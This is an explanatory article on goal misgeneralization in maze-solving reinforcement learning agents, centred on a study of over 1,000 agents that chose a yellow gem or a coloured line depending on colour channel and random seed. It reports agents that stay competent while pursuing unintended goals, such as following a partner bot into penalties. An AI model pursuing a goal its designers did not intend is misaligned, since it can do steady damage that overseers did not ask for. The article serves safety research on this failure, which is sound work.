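# Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents

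## What is goal misgeneralization, and what did the first colour-and-shape experiment show?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. In one of the simplest examples, researchers train an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contain a red line and a yellow gem but no yellow line. Training did not determine which of these objects counts as the goal, yet in an experiment published in 2022 the agent went for the gem nine times out of ten.

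A year later, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They traced much of the agents' behaviour to the colour channel in which each agent had learned to detect its goal, and they call the choice of channel arbitrary. They also found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent pursued, and that on the order of 1 in 500 agents behaved unlike nearly all the others.

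### How a maze agent learns, and what it receives

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct moves. As it acts, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers inside its neural network, so that moves that led to reward become more likely. The maze is a modified game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels on demand. Each level is one maze, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with its own layout, goal position and background texture. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 500 steps.

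The agent learns "from pixels", meaning that its only information about the maze is a 64 × 64 pixel picture. The picture enters the network as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has no channel of its own, so a pure yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. A pure red pixel has a high value only in the red channel. The network therefore receives a yellow line as one line in the red channel and another in the green.

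Training also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. In these experiments, those choices are the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on, so two agents with the same code, reward and number of training steps can still differ in both if their seeds differ.

### Competent at the wrong thing

Suppose an agent is trained to maximize a reward R, and its environment then changes so that it is out-of-distribution, meaning that its situation differs from those it trained on. Its goal has misgeneralized if it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′, and so earns little of R. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave this definition under an older name, and called R′ the agent's behavioural objective. A later version of that work, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement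 Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), made the term "goal misgeneralization" standard and gave the first explicit experimental demonstrations of it.

The word "appearing" is deliberate and reflects the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. Saying that an agent "prefers" yellow is therefore a prediction about where it will walk, and doesn't require finding a representation of that goal in the network.

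An agent can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently, which is called a capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both this and goal misgeneralization. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by a partner bot that followed the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down at test time, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead kept the view normal but used a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle, collecting penalties and scoring far worse than it would have by moving randomly. The distinction matters to safety researchers because a competent agent with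 the wrong goal can do steady damage, while an incompetent one mostly fails to achieve anything.

The reward in that experiment was correct, since the agent received it only for the right order. A correct reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which designers mistakenly reward something they do not want and the agent does it. Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming to incorrect feedback, and goal misgeneralization to feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal.

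They are stricter than Langosco and colleagues because they also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The agent in the original experiment may not always have met this requirement. It could find its way through any maze to a gem, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that the shrunken images it was given often lost the line altogether.

### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

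*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when a training environment fits more than one goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training covers. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the definition applies to any training environment.

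Every training maze contains a single goal object, a yellow line, so the shortest route to the line is also the shortest route to the yellow thing. Any policy that is best for the goal "reach the line" is therefore also best for the goal "reach the yellow thing". Colour and shape are confounded cues, meaning that they always occur together in training, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, the two goals require different routes.

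Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if two conditions hold: the method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges badly from it elsewhere. The proof shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the method doesn't favour some capable agents over others, which real training methods do.

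The broader condition is underspecification, in which training leaves several solutions equally good even though they behave differently in new situations. Which solution the agent learns may depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues write that inductive biases determine how the agent's objective carries over when the training reward has no straightforward generalization. Shah and colleagues write that two settings of a network's weights can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and that which one a training run reaches depends on both inductive biases and random effects, such as the starting weights. They acknowledge that a designer can learn from this account that both outcomes are possible, but not which one will occur.

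Repeated tests of one agent cannot show whether its choice came from bias or luck, so several agents must be trained with different seeds. They should all make the same choice if a strong shared bias acts alone, but their choices should vary if the starting weights alone break a tie.

### The original maze experiment

Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese that normally serves as the goal in the Procgen maze with a yellow diagonal line, placed at a random position in each level. In a companion experiment, they had kept the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner whether or not the cheese was there. Randomizing the line's position prevented the agent from learning a fixed location instead of the goal, so its choice at test time depended on what the object looked like.

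They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. It reached the gem in 89% of 102 test runs. The count excludes cases in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, which is reasonable because stepping on the line in those cases doesn't show what the agent was heading for.

With 102 runs, the sampling error on that 89% is about three percentage points, so the lean towards the gem is far too large to be explained by which mazes happened to come up. It is less clear how far the result extends to other agents. The paper describes training "an RL agent", and the percentage appears to come from that one agent. Langosco and colleagues say their results were consistent across multiple random seeds, which suggests that other agents behaved similarly, but such a general statement doesn't rule out a minority that behaved differently.

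A version of the experiment with other shapes, reported by Koch and colleagues in 2021, gives some evidence that the agent is not especially drawn to gems. The agent trained on a yellow gem and was then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it almost always went to the star, which matched the training object in colour but not in shape.

### Why reward could not settle the matter

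Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that the agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line is goal misgeneralization if the designer intended the goal to be a line. If the designer had wanted yellow objects, the same choice would have been correct, and going to the red line would have been the failure. Neither the code nor the reward shows which goal was intended. The agent received +10 for touching an object that was both yellow and a line, so it would have received the same rewards at the same times under either intention.

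By contrast, the goal was clearly the coin in Langosco and colleagues' best-known demonstration, which used the platform game CoinRun. The misleading cue was the coin's position, which was always at the far right of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made this much less common.

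Those few levels helped because they rewarded running to the end and collecting the coin differently. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generalize this explanation. A proxy goal is one that mostly calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so the level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Distinguishing levels, where the two goals call for different behaviour, do provide one, but there have to be enough of them. Training never reaches a perfect score, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the accepted shortfall, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as good enough. The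 2% that worked so well in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other environments.

In the yellow-line maze, no training level distinguished the goal of reaching a line from the goal of reaching something yellow. More training on the same kind of level could have made the agent faster, but could not have given it a reason to favour lines over yellow things, or the reverse. A designer who cared about shape would have had to change the levels, for instance by adding yellow gems that gave no reward.

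### A taste for colour, or a quirk of the maze?

Since the reward did not distinguish colour from shape, something else must have caused the agent's preference for yellow, and the 2022 result has quite different possible explanations. One is a general bias towards colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention an argument that such a bias is to be expected because the pixel values the agent receives encode colour directly, while the network has to learn to extract shape from how the pixels are arranged. On that view, the agent used the feature that was easier to learn, and agents in other environments should tend to do the same. Whether they do is an open question, since Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape influenced agents' choices more strongly than colour in their mazes.

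Alternatively, the result may depend on the details of this setup, namely the particular objects and backgrounds and the fact that the network receives yellow as red plus green. The original test compared a yellow object with a red line and tried no other colour for the line. If those details were responsible, replacing the red line with a green one might make some agents go to the line, even though the change should make no difference to an agent that simply goes for yellow.

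## How did Ramanauskas and Şimşek test it, and what did their agents do?

To learn whether a different line would have changed the result, researchers had to train many agents and vary the objects. The original maze was slow and unreliable for this, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler one. They presented a short paper on the work at a workshop of NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference, and released their code, trained agents and data. One reviewer said the paper could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant". In a LessWrong post, also titled *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, its author cheerfully agrees and asks for more work of the same kind.

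### A line the agent often could not see

The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at 100 randomly selected levels and found that the line had disappeared completely in about half of them, and the gem in about 20%. The objects that remained were patches of one to four coloured pixels, which kept very little of their shape.

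Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the original preference for the gem is a "relatively weak" result, since the agent could not see the red line half the time. The yellow line was sometimes invisible in training too, so the agent may have learned a fallback for finding a goal it couldn't see, such as following the left-hand wall.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. An agent with no preference would walk to whichever object it could see, and if it could see both or neither, it would be equally likely to reach either one first. If the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, this agent would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The 89% that Langosco and colleagues measured should therefore be compared with something like 65% rather than 50%. It is still far above 65%, so poor visibility probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

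There were smaller flaws as well. The gem's yellow did not quite match the training line's, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### A smaller, cleaner maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem in the eight colours made by setting each colour channel to either 0 or 255: black, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan, purple and white. A yellow line and a yellow gem were now exactly the same colour. They also fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares and removed the padding around it, so that each square was about 13 × 13 pixels in the agent's image and both shapes remained visible.

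Two further changes made it possible to test agents in bulk. In the original mazes, one object could block the only route to the other, so Langosco and colleagues had to exclude some runs from their count. The new mazes have no dead ends, so there is always a way round. In the test mazes, touching either object ends the episode, and the two objects give different rewards, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could tell from the reward which one the agent reached. The agent doesn't learn from this reward because its training is already over.

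The simplification also made training much faster. Training an agent in the original environment took about 40 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip usually used to train neural networks. In the new maze it took about 40 minutes, mainly because the agents needed only 10 million steps of practice, compared with the 200 million that Langosco and colleagues used. Training all 1,012 agents in the project therefore needed about 675 GPU hours, or four weeks on one processor, instead of about 40,500 GPU hours, or more than four and a half years.

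The agents fall into six groups:

| Object in training | Background | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line | Nine textures | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

Within each group, only the random seed differs from one agent to the next.

### Measuring what an agent goes for

To tell goal misgeneralization from a capability failure, Ramanauskas and Şimşek took two measurements in every test, which they call capability and preference.

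They measured capability by mean episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent that moves at random takes about 96. They point out that the average can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200. With a limit of 500 steps, an otherwise perfect agent that gets stuck in a fifth of the levels would look about as slow as a random one. They report that this rarely happened.

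An agent's preference for an object is the share of test episodes in which it reaches that object before the other. Even an agent that always heads for the gem would score below 100%, because the maze is so small that it will sometimes step on the line on its way, which ends the episode. To estimate how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treat 80% as full preference. Langosco and colleagues had used the same method in CoinRun, where they measured how often an agent would bump into a coin it could not see.

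The scale therefore runs from about 20% to about 80%, with indifference at 50%. The end points are approximate because they come from one agent, and an agent that wanders more would hit the wrong object more often. An agent could score 50% by choosing at random, or by always going to the nearer object regardless of colour or shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels, none of which they had used in training. With that many levels, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two agents cannot be an accident of the test. (The mazes of Brown and Young, who used 100 episodes for each pair of objects and one seed per agent, allow an error of up to 5 points.)

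The first agent in the new maze behaved like the 2022 agent. After training on a yellow line, it reached a yellow gem before a red line 81% of the time and took 4 steps on average. On this scale, 81% amounts to full preference, because it includes forced crossings, which the original figure of 89% left out.

### Three lines against one yellow gem

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. They gave all 100 a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, then repeated the test with the same gem and a green line, and again with a blue line.

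With the red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem and remained competent. Several were just as competent but had no preference, and reached each object about half the time. The original finding therefore holds for the typical agent, but a smaller experiment could easily miss the exceptions. If 5 agents in 100 were indifferent, a team that trained five agents would have about a 77% chance of seeing no indifferent ones. That may be why Langosco and colleagues found their results consistent across seeds.

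The green line produced a much wider range of behaviour. Most agents were again competent, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek name each agent after its random seed. In the LessWrong post's two examples, Agent-3016 goes for the green line and Agent-3472 for the yellow gem, and both are fully capable.

This pair is the best evidence that a change of seed can change an agent's goal, and it comes from the green-line test. In the original test, with the red line, some seeds produced agents that pursued the gem and others produced agents that had no preference, but there was no group of agents that competently chose the line. The results from the 100 agents therefore do not support the idea that retraining the 2022 agent could easily have yielded one that preferred red lines to yellow gems.

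When the line was blue, every agent preferred the gem, and some became less competent. The loss of competence is odd, because the yellow gem was still there and only the object the agents were not choosing had changed.

The three tests rule out the simplest descriptions of what many of these agents had learned. An agent that simply pursued yellow things should have treated green and red lines alike. Pursuing lines in general doesn't fit the agents that chose the green line either, because they chose the gem over the blue line. The LessWrong post overstates the role of shape when it describes a preference for the green line as a preference for the shape. Agent-3016 pursues green lines, and if it pursues lines in general, something must have stopped it from recognizing a blue one.

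It is also unclear whether Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 behaved differently because of their starting weights or their training mazes, since the seed set both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare these loosely to genes and environment. One agent might have begun with weights that already responded more strongly to some visual features, or it might have met a run of early mazes in which those features were more useful. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences for 270 Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by using one seed for the starting weights and another for the order of the training data. Repeating the maze experiment this way would take little compute. Ten sets of starting weights combined with ten sequences of mazes would make 100 runs, or about 67 GPU hours.

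### Looking for rare agents

Some dots in the scatter plots lay far from all the others. To find out how unusual an agent could be, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a much larger group of 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the highest value in all three colour channels, so agents had more ways to solve the task. They could learn to detect the line through any one channel or any combination.

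Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran each agent through 11 tests, each with a different pair of objects and 1,000 levels. These tests made up about 5.6 million of the more than 10 million episodes they ran in all. Each test measured a preference and a capability, which gave 22 numbers per agent. They searched the resulting table with clustering and outlier-detection software, and by sorting the columns and looking at the extremes.

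The best example of goal misgeneralization that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found is Agent-439. It was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Agent-439 was an outlier on this test, but its choice was not strange in itself. The gem had the colour of the training object and the wrong shape, and most of the first 100 agents had made the same kind of choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

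Agent-2875 had a different kind of failure, a capability failure. It was strongly drawn to purple lines, but when both objects were lines that each appeared in only one colour channel (red, green or blue), it did worse than an agent moving at random. Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, both copies of the object it had learned to reach.

Other agents on the list differed in how they responded to colour:

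- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which these two agents seemed to ignore.
- Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both had a very high preference for blue lines. When the choice was between a red line and a green line, Agent-410 coped and Agent-1278 did not.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but was much less capable with single-channel colours.

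One entry on the list, Agent-6406's circular preference, is probably an accident. The agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that the shares were all between 45% and 50% and call the circle "almost surely just a statistical artefact". That is plausible. If a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons, two of the eight possible results would form a circle, so a quarter of agents with no real preference would appear to have a circular one.

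### How rare is one in 500?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe their outliers as occurring "on a scale of 1 in 500". The figure comes from single cases such as Agent-439, so it is a rough estimate. If one agent in 512 shows some behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

Even that interval makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, because it is valid only if the researchers decided in advance what to look for. They instead searched more than 11,000 numbers for anything unusual. An agent can be unusual in a great many ways, and each may be far rarer than 1 in 500, but any that turns up once in a group of 512 will seem to have a rate of 1 in 512. A fair test would be to define Agent-439's behaviour in advance, train a new group of agents and count how many show it.

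However, unusual agents of all kinds, taken together, were more common than the slogan implies. The list contains ten of the 512 agents, or nine without Agent-6406, which is closer to 1 in 50. This figure is also loose, since it depends on where Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew the line between odd and ordinary. But it estimates how often training produces an agent that is surprising in some way nobody knew beforehand, which is different from the earlier figure and perhaps more useful.

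Agent-439's strong preference was measured over 1,000 levels, so it is not noise, and anyone can test it again because Ramanauskas and Şimşek released their trained agents. It is uncertain how often training would produce another agent like it. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 512, researchers would have to train about 1,530 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That would take about 1,020 GPU hours in the simplified maze and about 61,000 in the original. All the other groups in the study had 100 agents, and a group of that size would contain none about four times out of five.

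## Does the choice of colour channel explain the agents' preferences?

A yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel of the image the network receives, so an agent can learn to find it through either. To explain why the line's colour mattered so much, Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesize that each agent comes to rely on one or both of these channels, that the choice is arbitrary, and that it later determines which objects the agent goes for.

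### What each agent can see

On a black background, all three channels are zero, so an object shows up only in the channels where its value is 255.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
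| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that has learned to use only the green channel would see the gem but not the line. It should walk to the gem and score about 80%, the score that indicates full preference. This would look like a preference for colour over shape, although the agent never compared the two. The prediction is the same for a blue line, which the agent also can't see. With a green line, the agent sees both objects equally brightly. If it has learned only to approach whatever appears in the green channel, it should reach each one first about half the time.

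An agent that uses only the red channel should go for the gem when the line is green or blue, because it can't see the line, and have no preference when the line is red. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, an agent that uses only one of those channels should take the line it can see, and an agent that uses both could take either.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also propose that the agents that preferred the green line to the gem were the ones that had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through the green channel. This doesn't follow from the table, because the green line and the gem are equally visible to such an agent. Something else has to explain the preference, and shape is the obvious candidate. In the green channel, a green line on black is identical to the yellow line used in training, while the gem is a shape the agent has never seen, so an agent that had learned anything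 about the shape of its goal would go to the line.

If the paper's hypothesis is true, the colour channel only determines which objects an agent can see, and shape may still decide which of those it prefers. An agent that takes a yellow gem over a red line might prefer lines to gems whenever it can see both. The paper doesn't spell this out, and says that under its hypothesis the misgeneralization happens "mostly through colour".

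### Taking the textures away

To simplify the task, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents to reach a yellow line on plain black backgrounds and tested each one in 14 setups. The red-line and green-line tests, which had given very different results on textured backgrounds, now gave much more similar ones. The hypothesis predicts this if about as many agents rely on red as on green, because replacing a red line with a green one then only swaps the roles of the two groups.

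Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested the agents on a red line against a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek take this as a sign that those agents had learned to use both channels. This test gives the best support for the hypothesis because both objects had the same shape as the training line, so shape could not influence the choice.

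The textures could have caused the earlier difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the colours of the nine textures are unevenly distributed over the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. If the yellow line stood out better in the green channel, more agents would have learned to find it there. Most would have missed a red line and taken the gem, but they would have seen a green line, and many would have chosen it for its shape. (A red line on a texture appears in the green channel as a dark streak, but the agent has learned to look for a bright one.) This explanation matches the results, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek say only that the uneven backgrounds probably caused the difference. The claim that green was the easier channel is inferred from the agents' preferences.

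If the choice of channel explains the agents' preferences, that choice was not arbitrary on textured backgrounds, which led most agents to the same channel. It may have been close to arbitrary on black backgrounds, where the yellow line is equally bright in both channels. Even there, the agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some capability when tested with those two lines, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the maze walls, or even of the mouse that marks the agent's position, may be responsible for this difference.

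They also tried plain grey backgrounds, with 100 agents trained on a yellow line and 100 on a red one. The difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared again, as they had expected, which makes it more likely that the uneven textures had caused it. However, the agents lost much more capability than on black, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't explain why. On grey, a value of zero is darker than the background, so every line is visible in all three channels, bright in some and dark in others. A green line matches a yellow one in the green and blue channels but is its opposite in the red, and these conflicting signals may have confused the agents.

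### How much the regression explains

If an agent prefers green lines to red ones because it can't see red, it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black, predicting each agent's preference for the gem over the red line from its preference for the green line over the red line. The R² was 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second. They call the relationship "reasonably strong" but "less robust than we expected".

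Each test used 1,000 levels, so very little of the remaining 44% can be measurement noise. Even if the agents' preferences had a standard deviation of only 10 points, sampling error would make up less than 3% of the variance. Shape is a more likely source. Agents that can't see the red line should all score about 80% for the gem. Agents that can see it could score anywhere from 80% down to 20%, depending on how much the goal's shape affects their choice, which we can't infer from the colour channel they use.

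The 56% needs careful interpretation because both tests contain a red line. An agent unusually drawn to red lines, for any reason, will score low on both measures, and one that avoids them will score high on both. This would produce a correlation even if the reason had nothing to do with colour channels. A test of a green gem against a red gem would have been a better predictor because it shares no object with the test it is supposed to predict.

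### Agents that do not fit

Agent-8894 is one of the agents furthest from the regression line. It prefers the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. The first preference suggests that it relies mainly on the green channel, but then it should have chosen the gem, which is bright in green, over a red line that it could barely see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek guess that it learned to detect the line's shape and also favours green, though less strongly. If so, it did roughly what a designer who wanted lines would have hoped for. However, an agent that avoided gems for some other reason would make the same choices, and they say it would be informative to find out how this one works.

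The agents trained to reach a red line on black are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. A red line appears in only one channel, so these 100 agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. When they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they "do not know how to explain this".

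In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the line these agents had trained on, and the gem is equally bright but has the wrong shape. An agent that used only this channel and recognised its goal by shape should have gone to the line. Some agents may have responded to the amount of red instead, which could favour the gem if it covers more pixels. Or the extra green in the yellow line may have led them to avoid it.

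Some evidence suggests that these agents did notice other colours. Given a choice between a red line and a blue or green one, some preferred the red line more than 80% of the time. An agent that can't see the second line should bump into it in about 20% of episodes, so a preference above 80% suggests that the agent was steering around that line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls. That would make sense, because an agent has to see the walls to get through a maze, so it has reason to use every channel in which they appear.

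A red line on black is therefore less controlled than it seems, because "go to the red thing", "go to the thing that is red and not green" and "go to the line" all earn the same reward in training. The simplest explanation for the even split is that some agents learned more about colour and others more about shape, depending on the seed. That would be the original kind of colour-versus-shape misgeneralization, which the choice between a red and a green channel cannot explain.

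Agent-1983, from the same group, slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. When it had to choose between a blue line and a green line, it competently navigated to the blue one. A blue line on black is absent from the red channel, so the agent must have been using the blue channel, in which its training goal never appeared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask why it learned to seek a blue line but offer no answer. Brown and Young found that training on one feature could change the value of another, but in the model they fitted to their agents, training on red slightly lowered the value of blue.

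Some of the agents trained on yellow also lost capability when the maze contained a blue line and a yellow gem. If these agents found their goal through the red or green channel, a blue line on black should have been invisible to them and harmless, so they must have been using the blue channel for something. They too may have mistaken the line for a wall blocking their way to the gem.

### A test that would decide

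All this evidence comes from observing where agents walk. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not examine the networks' internals to see which channel each one used. They inferred an agent's channel from some of its preferences and used it to explain others. In their abstract, they attribute the behaviour without qualification to agents detecting the goal "through a specific colour channel". The evidence supports the weaker claim in their conclusion, where they attribute only "part of" the behaviour to the colour encoding.

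In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right corner. About halfway through the network, they found eleven grids of internal values that tracked the position of the cheese. These grids are also called channels, but they have nothing to do with colour. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. A similar experiment could show whether the part of a network that tracks the yellow line responds to red, green or both.

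Behavioural tests can also give strong evidence if they could show an explanation to be false. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating falsifiable explanations and then changing the game to test them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did much of this by recolouring objects and backgrounds, and reported the prediction that failed.

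Most of their tests are limited because they measure a choice between two visible objects. The agents trained on black also faced mazes with only a yellow line visible, or with nothing visible, but neither test separates the red channel from the green. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a conflict between two cues shows which one dominates, but not how much a model depends on either in ordinary conditions. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured dependence by suppressing one kind of information at a time. One standard image classifier kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape.

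Researchers could run an equivalent test here by blanking one colour channel at a time and having each trained agent look for a yellow line with no other object present. An agent that relies on green should struggle without the green channel but do almost as well without the red one. This would identify the agent's channel without using its choices between objects, and researchers could then check how well the channel predicts those choices.

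However, blanking a whole channel would also alter the walls or the mouse if they contain that colour, so the agent might fail because it couldn't see the maze. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that accidentally changes other relevant things in this way. Jiang and colleagues make a related objection to the work of Burgert and colleagues, which is that a drop in accuracy depends on how much useful information the researchers removed as well as on how much the model relied on it. When Jiang and colleagues compared shape and texture at similar levels of damage, they reached the opposite conclusion, that the classifiers relied more on texture.

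A simple way round this on a black background is to remove the green from a yellow line, which leaves a red line, or the red, which leaves a green one. Researchers could place a single red line in the maze, then a single green line, without changing anything else. They would need to compare each agent's time with its own time in an empty-looking maze, because some agents need only 38 steps on average to reach an object when both objects are invisible, far fewer than an agent that moves at random. With 100 agents and 1,000 levels for each colour, the two tests would take 200,000 episodes, about 2% of the number that Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already run. Researchers could also vary the encoding before training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did when they changed how many input channels showed an object.

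The channel hypothesis would be supported if agents that found only the green line chose the gem over the red line, while agents that found both lines equally easily did not reliably do so. Agents trained on a red line need a different test, with a yellow line alone and then a red gem alone. Those that chose the gem might be unable to find a yellow line, or they might find it easily and still prefer the gem.

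## What have other studies found about chance, image encoding and the choice between features?

If the colour channel explains only part of the agents' behaviour, a general tendency of neural networks to favour colour or shape may explain some of the rest. Researchers looked for such a tendency in image classifiers years before anyone tested maze agents, and their results conflict.

### Colour and shape in image classifiers

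Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a classifier using a method from developmental psychology. In children, the

test shows a tendency to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. The classifier compared a photograph of an object with two others, one matching it in shape and one in colour. It chose the shape match 68% of the time on 50 sets of photographs from a psychology laboratory, and 97% of the time on 30 sets from the web.

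That classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Ritter and colleagues attribute its shape bias partly to the labels. If shape is the better guide to what a photograph shows, a network that relies on shape has learned its task. The result is therefore weak evidence about the yellow-line maze, where colour and shape were equally good guides.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background. They deliberately gave each class its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could sort the images by any of these features. They then tested the networks on images that mixed the features up. All three types of network sorted mainly by colour, with close to 100% accuracy. They argue that colour takes less information to describe than shape,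 and that many more settings of a network's weights solve the task through colour, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

This fits the argument that colour is easier to learn because the pixel values encode it directly. But a classifier only has to sort images, while a maze agent has to find an object and walk to it. The largest study of colour and shape in maze agents also found the opposite preference.

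### A formula for 298 maze agents

Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. The other 190 trained with a worthless second object present at least part of the time. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that had never appeared in a goal.

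The agents were mostly consistent in their choices between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's choices. The scores then predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could have predicted the choices this well if many agents had circular preferences. These results are about goals and not just competence, because the agents kept reaching some objects in preference to others.

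To predict the choices from an agent's training alone, Brown and Young built a small model in which every object has a value:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten 0s and 1s that marks the object's colour and shape, and w is a list of ten numbers that stands for what the agent has learned to value. S is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. When an agent can reach object a, object b or neither, the predicted probability that it reaches a is

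e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

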